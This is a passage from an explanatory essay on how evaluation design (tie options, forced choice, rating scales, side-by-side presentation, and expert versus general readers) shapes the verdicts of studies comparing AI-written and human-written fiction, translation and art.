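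Dropping ties therefore discards the most answers in the comparisons where equality is most plausible. In the closest comparisons in Lee's data, the winner's lead over 50% was 13.3 percentage points with ties dropped, 10.5 with ties split evenly and 9.3 with every tie counted against one model. Researchers need roughly twice as many judgements to detect a 9.3-point lead as a 13.3-point lead.

In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from three sets of Arena votes. They suspected that a tie often means the question was easy. If someone asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will both answer correctly, so the tie shows very little about either.

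To test this, they had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 questions from 0 to 5. Ties were 37% more likely on questions rated 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. Closeness in the models' overall ratings hardly predicted ties. Averaged over the three datasets, leaving ties out when updating the models' ratings improved predictions of later votes by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms, depending on the rating system, even though those votes still included ties.

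Part of the disagreement probably comes from definitions. Ties make up 30% to 40% of the votes in Tang and colleagues' data, far above Lee's 11.4%. In Chen and colleagues' larger log, ties and "both are bad" votes together make up 35.7%, so Tang and colleagues seem to have counted "both are bad" votes as ties. That would combine easy questions that both models answered well with hard ones that both failed, and could hide a link between ties and equal quality. Tang and colleagues also measure closeness differently from Lee, using ratings earned against all opponents rather than the votes between the two models.

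Lee's main analysis has only 34 pairs with enough votes, and six of those are close. The link between ties and closeness is plausible, but six pairs are weak support for a general rule.

Tang and colleagues' finding suggests that a high tie rate in a test of creative work may show only that the brief, such as a two-line birthday greeting, was too easy to separate good writers from ordinary ones. Researchers can check this by reporting ties for each brief and including some demanding ones. Tang and colleagues also found that requests rated most subjective produced a winner more often than others, and they suggest that creative tasks may provoke stronger reactions. Tests of fiction may therefore have fewer real ties than Arena does.

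### The case for forcing a choice

A tie option also has drawbacks. A paid reader with 20 pairs to judge can save effort by calling the difficult ones equal. Tie rates also depend partly on the judge, and forcing a choice removes that source of variation. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people comparing written arguments declared ties in 14% to 18% of comparisons, depending on the aspect of quality. Mistral-7B, a small language model doing the same task, declared ties in up to 92%.

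Forced choices can also reveal small differences that judges would not report if they could answer "equal". Suppose 1,000 people would call two stories equal, but 540 pick the AI story when they have to choose. If all of them were guessing, the count would fall between 469 and 531 about 95% of the time. The slight preference is therefore probably real, and a tie option would have hidden it. The result does not show whether such a slight preference matters.

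Two 2026 studies offer evidence on whether forcing a choice helps, and their results seem at first to conflict. Both used language models as judges, so they are only indirect evidence about human readers. Both also allowed ties, though the judges rarely declared them in the one study that reports how often they did.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that when an LLM judge had scored two answers equally, a direct comparison often led it to pick the one with the higher reference score. The judge, GPT-5, scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so 60% of the 7,000 pairs tied. When asked directly which answer was better, it declared a tie in only 3.9% of pairs. In the 3,662 pairs where its scores tied but the dataset's reference scores differed, its choice matched the reference 78.5% of the time. This agreement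 rose from 66% where the reference gap was small to 94% where it was large.

In Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the winners were less dependable. Two older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged pairs of good answers to 29 tasks, repeating each comparison 50 times. The two sets of answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The judges still usually picked winners, but on average 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority for that pair. On one reasoning task, 56% did. (A figure above 50% is possible only because the judge could also declare a tie.)

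The studies differ mainly in the pairs they examined. Landesberg's 78.5% covers only pairs in which the reference scores favored one answer, so it cannot show what the judge does when two answers are equally good. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers, and forcing a choice between them produced winners with little basis. Even so, the median rate of minority verdicts was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, so for many of the tasks the judge had a stable preference that its scores, crowded near the top of the scale, didn't show.

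A forced choice works well for finding which of two works is better when one of them is, but poorly for finding whether either is better, unless judges repeat their choices. Tests of AI against human work are usually meant to show whether either is better, at least when a result near 50% is possible.

Researchers can record both ties and slight leanings by first offering a tie option, then asking those who use it which work they would pick if they had to. The second answer records any slight leaning without counting it as a preference. Lam and colleagues instead asked people with no preference whether they could tell the samples apart, and some could while others couldn't. "Equal" can reasonably mean either that someone notices a difference and doesn't mind it or that they can't find one. A magazine considering AI stories might want to know which its readers mean.

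### Recording how much better

In Arena-Hard, an automated test of language models, an AI judge can rate either answer "significantly better" or "slightly better", or call a tie. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reproduces these five verdicts.

Suppose readers must choose between an AI story and a human story in each of 100 pairs, and they prefer the AI story in 58. Grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" can show whether the AI's 58 wins were small and its 42 losses large.

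| Verdict | AI story preferred | Human story preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 50 | 10 |
| Significantly better | 8 | 32 |
| Total | 58 | 42 |

Most of AI's wins were narrow, and when readers felt strongly, they chose the human story four times out of five.

Turning the grades into one score brings back some of the original difficulty, because somebody has to decide how many slight wins equal a significant one. If a slight win is worth 1 point and a significant win 1.5, AI leads by 62 to 58. If a significant win is worth 3 points, the human stories lead by 106 to 74. The two sides tie at about 1.67 points, and the verdicts give no basis for choosing a value, so it is safer to publish the table.

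The words on the scale also mean different things to different people. Two readers might both privately rate a human story 2 points above an AI one. The more cautious reader might answer "slightly" because they reserve "significantly" for gaps above 3 points, while the more emphatic reader answers "significantly". If the emphatic readers tend to prefer human writing, human stories will seem to win by larger margins even when the readers who prefer AI stories feel just as strongly. Adding more readers of the same kind won't remove this distortion.

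Researchers can reduce differences in how readers use the grades by giving everyone the same few practice pairs and checking where each reader separates "slightly better" from "much better". They can also define the grades by behaviour. "Slightly better" might mean that the reader would willingly finish either story but would start with this one, and "much better" that the reader would finish this one and abandon the other. Readers will still differ in how easily they abandon a story, but their answers will refer to the same act.

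## Do rating scales give the same verdict as choices?

Rating scales and choices often give different verdicts, even when the same people judge the same works. Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2024), in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, compared published human translations of books such as *Frankenstein* and *The Metamorphosis* with machine translations. The human version came out ahead in about 42% of paragraphs when students scored each translation from 0 to 6, but in 82% when the same students picked the best and worst of a small set.

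### Three ways to judge a translation

The study covered 188 paragraphs, translated between English and German or from either language into Chinese. Four students, one for each language pair, evaluated the translations using three schemes. In the first, they highlighted and classified errors, and the researchers deducted 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a passage too garbled to check. In the second, they rated each translation from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), with particular attention to style. In the third, best-worst scaling, they picked the best and the worst of four or five translations.

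Four professional translators also rated translations and marked errors freely, without using the students' categories. One of them tried best-worst scaling on 14 samples. The table gives the share of paragraphs in which the human translation beat the leading machine translations, from GPT-4o, DeepL, Google Translate and Qwen 2.

| Scheme | Students | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors | 42.7% | 62.8% |
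| Rating from 0 to 6 | 42.5% | 94.4% |
| Best-worst scaling | 82.1% | 100% |

The students gave the human translations a higher average rating (5.0) than GPT-4o's (4.6), so their 42.5% does not mean the human translators lost. To count as ahead, a human translation had to beat several machine translations, and a tie was not enough.

In the table, switching the students from ratings to best-worst scaling adds 40 percentage points, and replacing the students with professionals on the rating scale adds 52. These gains aren't directly comparable, because no professional rated the translations from German to Chinese and the two columns therefore cover different material. The results for each language pair allow a fairer comparison of how much the scale and the judge matter.

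| Language pair | Students, rating | Students, best-worst | Professionals, rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 60% | 67% | 100% |
| English to German | 60% | 87% | 83% |
| English to Chinese | 25% | 80% | 100% |
| German to Chinese | 25% | 95% | None |

On the three language pairs that both groups judged, the students' average rises from 48% to 78% when the scale changes, and the professionals' average is 94%. The change of scale therefore accounts for about 30 points, and expertise for about 46 (94% against 48%). Both figures are imprecise because each cell reflects the habits of one or two people. In German to English, the change of scale makes a difference of about one paragraph in 15.

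Best-worst scaling made more difference for students than for professionals. Professionals favoured the human translations almost every time on an ordinary rating scale, so best-worst scaling could add little. Students reached a similar verdict only with best-worst scaling, which compares the translations more directly.

Ties probably explain much of the difference between the students' ratings and their choices. The rating scale has only seven values, and the students' average ratings for human translators and GPT-4o were less than half a point apart near the top of it. If a student preferred the human version in 82 of 100 paragraphs but gave a machine version the same rating in 40 of those, the ratings would put the human version ahead in only 42. Best-worst scaling doesn't allow a tie for first place. The students also had about a dozen translations of each paragraph to rate, compared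 with four or five in best-worst scaling, so tiredness may have affected their ratings too.

The error-marking scheme has a different weakness. It can count the deliberate changes that good literary translators make as errors. One student marked an error where a translator had changed griffins to monsters for Chinese readers, to whom griffins mean nothing in particular. Conversely, 16.6% of GPT-4o's translations had no marked errors but still fell short of the human ones in wording or style.

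Zhang and colleagues count an evaluation scheme as adequate if it favours the human translations, because they assume that experienced translators, who can read the whole book and research its background, do better than machines. That assumption is reasonable for the systems of 2024, but someone testing whether human work is better can't rely on it to choose a scheme.

### Seeing one story or two

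An older experiment tested whether ratings change when judges see two works together. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, took 200 writing prompts from Reddit, each with a story by a user, and had GPT-2 write stories for the same prompts. GPT-2 is a language model from 2019 that often became incoherent within a paragraph, so judges in a sound test should have rated the human stories clearly higher.

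Workers on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Some workers saw only human stories, some saw only GPT-2's, and others saw one of each side by side. Three English teachers rated all the human stories first and GPT-2's a week later. The researchers ran the human-only test on three days with different workers, so the first row gives a range.

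| Judges and presentation | Stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, separately | Human | 3.86–4.00 | 3.92–4.11 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.37–3.73 |
| Crowd workers, separately | GPT-2 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Crowd workers, side by side | Human | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
| Crowd workers, side by side | GPT-2 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Teachers, separately | Human | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
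| Teachers, separately | GPT-2 | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

Crowd workers who rated only human stories or only GPT-2 stories gave the two similar scores. The average likability score for human stories differed by 0.36 points between workers on different days, more than the gap between human and GPT-2 stories on any of those days. When workers saw the two side by side, they rated the human stories clearly higher on everything except grammar. The gap opened because GPT-2's scores fell, most of all for relevance to the prompt, while the human stories' scores hardly rose. Workers seem to judge a story that strays from the prompt more harshly once they have seen one that follows it.

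The teachers told the two kinds of story apart without seeing them together, so separate ratings can work. But they had a basis for comparison, because they had read 200 human stories before they saw any of GPT-2's. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, while most crowd workers rated only one or two stories. On average, about 42% of the crowd ratings also came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a task, too little time to read a story and judge four qualities.

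Professional judges also become more consistent when they can see both works. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, asked professional translators to mark errors in machine translations of news articles, first one translation at a time and later two together. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, a translator who saw them separately marked it the same way in both only 24% of the time. When the translations were shown side by side, the figure rose to 67%. Such inconsistency can give two equally good texts different scores.

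### Qualities that need a comparison

In 1996 the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee proposed that such differences arise because some qualities are harder than others to judge without a comparison. He called this explanation evaluability. In his best-known example, one second-hand music dictionary has 10,000 entries and looks new, and another has 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Among people who saw only one dictionary, those shown the one that looked new offered more, since a torn cover is obviously bad but few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have. People who saw both offered more for the larger one.

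Readers can easily spot a spelling mistake in a single story, but it is harder for them to tell whether the story's treatment of a funeral is fresh or routine unless they know the genre well or have just read another story about a funeral. If machine prose is clean but routine, inexperienced readers who rate stories separately will tend to favour it. This difference in evaluability would also explain why the crowd workers, who had little to compare a story with, gained so much from seeing two.

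Comparing two works side by side can distort judgment too. The marketing researchers Stephen Nowlis and Itamar Simonson found in 1997 that people weigh attributes differently when choosing than when rating. People choosing between products give more weight to features that are easy to compare, such as price, while people rating products one at a time give more weight to features that are hard to compare but meaningful in themselves, such as a brand name. Readers choosing between two stories may therefore give too much weight to how closely each follows the brief, and may give more weight to a distinctive voice when rating.

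Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found a shift of this kind with chatbot answers. People sometimes gave a higher rating to the answer with more information but chose the more accurate one when comparing the two. The researchers converted ratings into preferences (a 5 beats a 4, and two 5s are a tie) and checked them against direct comparisons of the same answers. The two formats disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons.

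That figure exaggerates the effect of the format. Both formats allowed ties, and a tie in one with a winner in the other counted as a disagreement. People also disagree when the format stays the same. In direct comparisons, a fourth person matched the verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, even when a tie on just one side counted as half a match. The pairs on which the formats disagreed were also closer in quality than the rest.

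Even so, the format affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues used choices and ratings from another language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, to make two improved versions of a chatbot. The first version selected answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo would probably choose in a direct comparison, and the second selected answers it would probably rate highly. When people judged by choosing, the first version improved on the original by 11.2 percentage points and the second by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the improvements were 4 and 5 points, so the first version's advantage disappeared.

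#### Scores and choices for the same designs

In a more recent study, *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) asked 28 creative professionals to judge AI designs. For each brief, a professional compared four designs in every possible pair, with no ties allowed, and then scored each design from 1 to 5 on three qualities. The study included no human designs, but it shows how far scores and choices can differ when the same people give both. These are the results for web pages at the mockup stage, where a model turns a chosen direction into a detailed design.

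| Model | Following the brief | Usability | Visual appeal | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.97 | 4.03 | 3.73 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.60 | 3.90 | 3.63 | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 3.87 | 4.00 | 3.60 | 44% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 4.00 | 3.73 | 3.57 | 37% |

GPT-5.3 Codex was rated best at following the brief but won the fewest comparisons. Claude had the lowest average across the three scores but came second in the comparisons. Only the visual appeal scores rank the models in the same order as the comparisons, which would make sense if professionals choose largely on appearance. But the match could be luck, because the appeal scores of the last three models differ by only a few hundredths of a point, and a statistical test found no reliable difference between the four models' ratings at this stage.

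Hopkins and colleagues infer from the professionals' written comments that they decide in a rough order. They first require a design to be usable, then favour designs that follow the brief, and use visual appeal to decide between designs that are otherwise close. No average of three scores can reproduce this rule, because in an average, a high score for visual appeal can make up for a low score for usability.

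The way a researcher counts choices can also change the winner. At the first stage of the brand-image task, GPT Image 1.5 scored about 0.6 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro Image on all three qualities and won 63% of its comparisons, against 49% for Gemini. But Gemini's image ranked first among the four more often, in 38% of rankings against 33%, so best-worst scaling that counted only the "best" picks would have put Gemini ahead. The professionals seem to have disagreed more about Gemini's image.

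### How the design of a scale changes the scores

Two researchers can both ask for ratings and still measure different things. Of the 45 papers on computer-generated text that Karpinska and colleagues surveyed, 24 used a five-point scale, and 19 of those labelled only its two ends. Readers given a scale from "lowest" to "highest" have to decide for themselves what a 3 means. One may take it to mean as good as a published story, and another as good as a school essay.

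Full labels reduce this problem but can make it hard to separate good work from excellent work. In Zhang and colleagues' translation study, a 4 meant a translation kept most of the original's meaning and style, and a 6 meant it was perfect. A judge who focuses mainly on fidelity may give a faithful but flat translation a 5 or 6, which leaves hardly any room to score a brilliant one higher.

#### The number of points and the middle of the scale

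A scale with few points produces ties. If the scores for two works are unrelated and spread evenly over five points, the works will tie 20% of the time. The rate falls to 14% with seven points and 1% with 100. A finer scale preserves smaller differences, but people may not use all of it, and many of the small differences they record are accidental. A reader who gives one story 71 and another 73 might well reverse the two scores the next day.

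A finer scale does not guarantee a sensible verdict either. Song and colleagues recount that organisers of the main annual machine translation competition used to ask judges for scores from 0 to 100. As the machines improved, high-quality human translations began to score below machine output. The organisers later switched to professional judges who marked errors.

A rating scale with an odd number of points has a middle value, which can hide very different opinions. A reader might give a story 3 out of 5 because it was dull throughout, because they loved the first half and hated the second, or because they hadn't thought about it much. A scale with an even number of points has no middle value, so judges must lean one way, much as they must in a forced choice.

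#### Scores that pile up at the top

When most works get the highest score, a scale can't separate the good from the very good. In *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), users rated conversations with a chatbot from 1 to 5 and gave 44% of them a 5. Two conversations drawn at random from those ratings would tie about 28% of the time, compared with 20% if users had used all five points equally. An expert who reread 50 of the top-rated conversations gave 27 of them a 4 or less.

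Rating scales and choices can give different verdicts on AI prose, which rarely contains obvious faults. If readers give nearly every competent story a 6 or 7 out of 7, an AI story and a masterpiece may end up with almost the same average, and a researcher may report that the two are equal. Asking readers to choose between the two would still show which one they prefer.

Asking judges to compare items helps only if the items differ in the quality being judged. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) compared ratings from 1 to 7 with rankings of the same computer-written summaries. Rankings were more reliable than ratings for coherence. They weren't for repetition, because most summaries had none and earned the top rating, yet judges ranking them still had to put them in order.

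#### One overall score or several

A single overall score leaves each judge to decide what matters. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared people's overall scores for chatbot answers with the errors people found in them. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and inconsistencies had much smaller effects, so an answer with serious faults could still score well. Similarly, a reader who gives a novel excerpt one overall score may reward smooth prose and overlook a character whose name changes halfway through.

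Scoring plot, style and character separately may not solve the problem, because judges have trouble keeping such qualities apart. In the same study, judges received some answers that belonged to a different question. The mismatch should lower an answer's score for relevance but not for fluency or factual accuracy, which don't depend on the question. The judges struggled to separate these qualities, and the researchers suspect that a first impression of the whole answer affected every score.

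Even careful judges can give several scores that contradict their overall verdict. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017), a study of peer review at a large machine learning conference, found 55 pairs of papers in which a reviewer scored one paper higher than the other on all four criteria but ranked it lower. Some of these cases were probably slips, but others may reflect a quality that the four criteria missed. A reader may likewise prefer one story even though its rival has better grammar, a clearer plot and more vivid description.

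### How an average can pick the wrong story

Most studies that use ratings report the average, which treats each step on the scale as the same size. A 5 is better than a 4, and a 4 is better than a 3, but the two steps may not be equally large.

| Story | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| AI | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Suppose two readers rate two stories from 1 to 5. One gives the human story 5 and the AI story 4, and the other gives them 2 and 4. The AI story wins with an average of 4 against 3.5. But both readers may keep the 5 for stories they will remember for years and regard the step from 4 to 5 as three times as large as the others. A 5 would then count as 7, and the human story would win with an average of 4.5 against 4, although neither reader had changed a rating. A direct choice would produce a draw, because each reader prefers a different story.

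In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) prove that the worse option can get the higher average rating even if the steps on the scale are equal, because people have to round. In their model, a reader values a story at some number between 0 and 5 and reports that number rounded up to a whole number. Suppose a reader values two human stories at 2.9 and 4.9 and two AI stories at 3.1 and 4.1. The human stories are better on average, by 3.9 to 3.6. But the reader reports 3 and 5 for the human stories and 4 and 5 for the AI stories, so the AI stories have the higher average rating, 4.5 to 4.0.

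Rounding changes the difference between two averages by less than one point, so it can't account for a larger lead, such as the one in *Beauty Is Human* (2026). Participants who knew nothing about the source of ten poems rated the AI poems 5.30 out of 7 on average and the human ones 4.18, a lead of 1.12 points for AI. This result also shows that forced choice alone doesn't explain the preference for AI work in many blind tests. The students rated human translations above GPT-4o's, 5.0 to 4.6, but that lead is small enough for rounding to matter.

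#### Strict and generous judges

Readers also use different parts of the scale. If strict readers rate the human stories and generous readers rate the AI ones, the AI stories can score higher even if they are no better. Ratings shifted between days in Karpinska and colleagues' experiment, which shows how easily this happens with small, changing groups of workers. Having every reader rate both kinds of story removes the problem, because strictness then lowers both scores equally.

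Average ratings and choices can favor different stories when some readers spread their scores more widely than others. In a panel of three, two readers might each give the AI story 4 and the human story 3, while the third gives them 1 and 5. The human story wins by an average of 3.67 to 3, although two of the three readers preferred the AI one. The scores don't show whether the third reader cares more than the others or just likes extreme numbers. Researchers often rescale each reader's scores to a common average and spread, but this also erases any real difference in how strongly readers feel.

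Shared reference points are a better remedy where they exist. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend showing every judge one example of the best possible work and one of the worst, so that the ends of the scale mean the same thing to everyone. They think this can work for translation but not for fiction, because a story can be excellent in too many ways.

#### A test with GPT-3

To see whether these problems matter in practice, the researchers gave 90 crowd workers stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Each worker read five stories from each source, without knowing which source was human, and rated each story from 1 to 5. The workers also estimated, from 0 to 100, the chance that one source wrote better than another.

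On average, the workers rated the human stories 0.39 points lower than those of the largest model. But when they judged the two sources as writers, they estimated a 54% chance that the human source was better, not significantly different from 50%. These estimates also ranked the four models in order of size, as the researchers expected, while the ratings distinguished only the smallest model from the next smallest.

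The researchers conclude, plausibly, that the ratings distorted what the workers thought, but their test depends on knowing the right answer beforehand. They assumed that a larger model writes better stories and that readers in 2022 couldn't tell the largest model's work from a person's. The lower rating for human stories was also significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. The experiment is good evidence that the two formats can give different verdicts on human and AI writing, but weaker evidence about which format was right.

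### When ratings and choices agree

Ratings and choices differ more on single passages than on overall results. Song and colleagues picked ten pairs of translation systems of similar quality and had the same professional translators judge each pair in three ways: marking errors in each translation separately, marking errors with the two translations side by side, and choosing the better translation on a five-level graded scale. The three formats gave the same winner in nine of the ten pairs. In the tenth, the graded choices showed no significant difference. For single passages, separate error marking and graded choices gave the same result only a little more than half the time.

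One of the ten pairs compared a human translator with GPT-4 on news translated from English into German. The human translation was rated better in every format. The difference was statistically significant when judges marked errors separately and when they made a graded choice, but not when they marked errors side by side. A researcher who used only side-by-side error marking might have reported that GPT-4 translated as well as the human.

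The formats also differed in how often they produced ties. In Chinese-to-English translation, 7% of passages tied when translators marked errors separately and 19% tied when they chose between two translations. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the rating scale probably produced more ties than the comparison, because best-worst scaling didn't allow a tie for first place. Neither kind of format always produces more ties, because the number depends on how fine the scores are and whether a choice includes a tie option.

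In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had 94 people rate two chatbot answers on a slider from 1 to 100 and then name the better one or declare a tie. Some people read the answers and others heard a computer voice speak them.

People who declared a tie had rated the two answers only 3 or 4 points apart on average. Those who named a winner had rated them 42 points apart on average if they had read the answers, but only 28 if they had heard them. Ratings and choices made in the same sitting therefore agreed well, perhaps because people wanted their choice to match the ratings they had just given. But a 30-point gap doesn't mean the same thing for text as for sound, so researchers comparing AI's lead in fiction with its lead in music can't assume that a point means the same in both.

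Ratings don't remove the influence of order either. Whether they read or listened, people rated the second answer slightly higher.

#### Using ratings and choices together

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, compared the two formats with experts in Chinese painting. They used 150 paintings in three genres, with five experts judging each genre. The experts rated every painting from 1 to 5 on qualities such as brushwork and composition, and also compared the paintings in pairs, with ties allowed. Few other studies use the same judges and the same works for both formats, though this one did not test AI art.

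The five experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. On a measure where 1 means that all five ranked the paintings identically, the comparisons scored 0.795 and the ratings 0.697. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of genre and quality, and the difference tended to be larger for subjective qualities, such as the feeling that a painting conveys.

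Comparisons also took far more work, with 45,900 judgements against 3,750 ratings. More judgements usually make a ranking steadier, so the larger number could have explained the whole difference in agreement. The researchers repeated the analysis with equal numbers of judgements, and the comparisons still produced more agreement. That doesn't make the comparisons more accurate, because five experts may agree when a comparison draws their attention to the same obvious feature.

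Zhao and colleagues then combined the formats. They used the comparisons to rank the paintings, and used a few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points. A painting that ranked between an agreed 3 and an agreed 4 would get a score between the two. Adding the fixed points reduced the average difference between two standard methods of turning comparisons into scores from 0.28 to 0.16 points on the five-point scale.

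The same approach would suit a comparison of AI and human stories. Readers could choose between the stories in each pair and also rate a few stories ranging from poor to excellent. These ratings would provide an absolute standard, which a win rate lacks.

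## Do the judges and the length of the excerpt decide the result?

The choice of judges can reverse a result, since experts and general readers have picked different winners from the same texts. Length probably matters too, but the evidence is weaker because researchers who use longer works have usually changed the judges and the writers as well.

### Why studies of AI fiction disagree

In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) tried to explain why AI fiction beats human fiction in some studies and loses badly in others. They reanalysed five earlier datasets, with 1,471 texts and 101 readers in all. The readers had scored each text on several qualities instead of choosing between two texts, so Marco and colleagues combined the scores to work out which texts each reader preferred. They give a preference rate for four of the five datasets.

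| Texts | Length in words | Human writers | AI systems | Readers | AI favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film synopses | About 80 | Contributors to public film databases | BART-large, a small model | 68 business students | 58% |
| A comic fight with a pterodactyl | 250–1,200 | Writing students | 12 models | 10 creative writing students | 23% |
| Synopses of imaginary films | About 600 | The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 6 literary experts | 13% |
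| Short stories | 1,000–2,400 | *New Yorker* authors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1.3 | 7 critics and writers | 2% |

AI does worse in tests with longer texts, but those tests also have more expert readers and more distinguished human writers, and either difference could explain the worse results.

The AI systems also differ. The 23% for the pterodactyl stories is an average across 12 models, several of them weak. GPT-4 scored higher than the human writers on most of the qualities that the students rated, so a test with GPT-4 alone might have favoured AI. In the fifth dataset, crowd workers read stories by ten early AI systems, of which GPT-2 was the best, and scored the human stories higher on all six qualities. General readers clearly don't prefer AI fiction when it is written badly enough.

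To isolate the effect of the judges, researchers have to give different groups of judges the same texts. When Chakrabarty and colleagues did this, MFA writers chose prompted AI over human writing 27% of the time, compared with 57% for general readers. If the researchers had pooled the two groups, AI would have won only if general readers had made more than about 77% of the judgements.

### What each group of readers rewards

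Marco and colleagues used software to measure 17 features of every text, such as sentence length, variety of themes and how easily a language model could predict the wording. For each reader, they trained a statistical model to predict which of two texts that reader had scored higher, given only the differences in these features. They treated the features that most improved the predictions as that reader's priorities.

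Finally, software sorted the readers into two groups by their priorities, without data on who was an expert. Most of the business students and crowd workers ended up in one group, and most of the critics and professional writers in the other. The creative writing students were divided between them.

The mostly non-expert group gave more weight to sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. The AI synopses that the business students tended to favour used easier words than the human ones, though their sentences were longer (28 words on average, against 25) and their grammar was more complex.

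The mostly expert group gave more weight to the variety of themes, changes in sentence length, the range of rhetorical devices and the emotional tone. The experts liked the tone of Pron's synopses, which averaged 0.05 on a sentiment scale where 0 is neutral and positive numbers are cheerful, with large swings in both directions. GPT-4's synopses averaged 0.78 and varied much less. Both groups gave similar weight to unpredictable wording, which the researchers used as a rough measure of originality.

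These profiles are plausible, but the two groups read different texts, which could explain some of the difference. The AI synopses contained fewer than one kind of rhetorical device on average, while the *New Yorker* stories contained about ten, so the business students had little chance to reward a range of devices. The split among the writing students is better evidence that readers themselves differ, because those students all judged stories written from the same prompt, though each read only 13.

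Another reason to doubt the finding about vocabulary is that the published lexical diversity scores for the synopses are negative. The measure divides one count by another, so negative scores should be impossible.

### Experts or general readers?

Experts decide which stories magazines publish and which books win prizes, so a claim that AI writes at a professional level needs their judgement. Some psychologists even define creativity by expert judgement. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes Teresa Amabile and Julianna Pillemer, who consider a product creative to the extent that expert raters independently agree that it is.

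Experts also tend to agree more, as Chakrabarty's MFA writers did, but not about everything. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists a kappa of only 0.27 for experts who applied 14 yes-or-no tests of craft to the *New Yorker* stories and their AI rivals, and 0.19 for comedians rating the originality of jokes. The story experts often disagreed about whether a story passed a particular test, but they still ranked the human story first in 89% of the sets of four.

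Agreement doesn't prove that experts are right, either, because judges can share a mistaken assumption (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, *Data Annotation as Measurement*, 2026). Chakrabarty's expert readers judged their colleagues' excerpts and may have rewarded a style they had all learned in similar programmes. That could help explain why they rejected prompted AI, but not why they later preferred fine-tuned AI.

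Houghton Mifflin's rejection of a prize-winning novel in a 1975 experiment is weak evidence that experts can't judge writing. A writer named Ross had retyped Jerzy Kosinski's *Steps* and submitted it to publishers under a pseudonym. Houghton Mifflin's rejection letter, quoted in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, says that several people there had read it "with admiration for writing and style". The editors seem to have recognised good prose and rejected the book anyway.

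General readers make up most of the audience, so their choices matter more than those of 28 writers if the question is whether AI books could take sales from human authors. But college graduates on a website for paid studies may not be the people who buy literary novels. A publisher of romance fiction would learn more from regular romance readers than from either of Chakrabarty's groups.

Experts can say whether a story meets the standards of their profession, and general readers can say whether they would enjoy it. A story can meet those standards without being enjoyable, or the reverse, so researchers who recruit both groups should report each group's results separately.

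### What low agreement can mean

The general readers' kappa of 0.08 on the quality of prompted AI could come from varied tastes or from careless reading. If 30% of a panel read carefully and always agreed with one another, while the other 70% clicked at random, kappa would be about 0.07.

What a 57% win rate for AI means depends on how many people read carefully. If everyone did, it shows a slight overall preference among people with varied tastes. If 70% clicked at random, their choices split evenly, so the careful readers must have chosen AI about 73% of the time. That much random clicking is unlikely in a study that screened its readers, but even a smaller amount would make the careful readers' preference look weaker than it was.

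#### Asking the same people again

Repeating pairs can reveal careless readers as well as those with no preference. People who click at random repeat only half their choices, so the invented panel above would repeat 65%. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, recommend measuring each person's consistency as well as agreement between people.

In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) asked 95 women, mostly psychology students, to rate 100 abstract paintings from 1 to 7, and to rate them again a week later. Each woman's two sets of ratings were fairly consistent, correlating at about 0.71, but the ratings of any two women correlated only weakly, at about 0.2 on average.

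The researchers then split the variation in the ratings by source. Among the women told to follow their own taste, 16% of the variation came from shared taste, meaning that some paintings were more widely liked than others. Another 46% came from private taste, meaning individual women's lasting likes and dislikes for particular paintings. Most of the rest was random error (23%) or differences in how generously the women rated everything (13%). Private taste therefore accounted for about 74% of the variation due to taste. For photographs of faces, it accounted for 36%.

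Literary prose may well fall somewhere between the two, because readers share some standards, such as whether a sentence makes sense. A study of paintings can't establish how much readers agree about prose, but it does show that judges can have real preferences and still agree very little.

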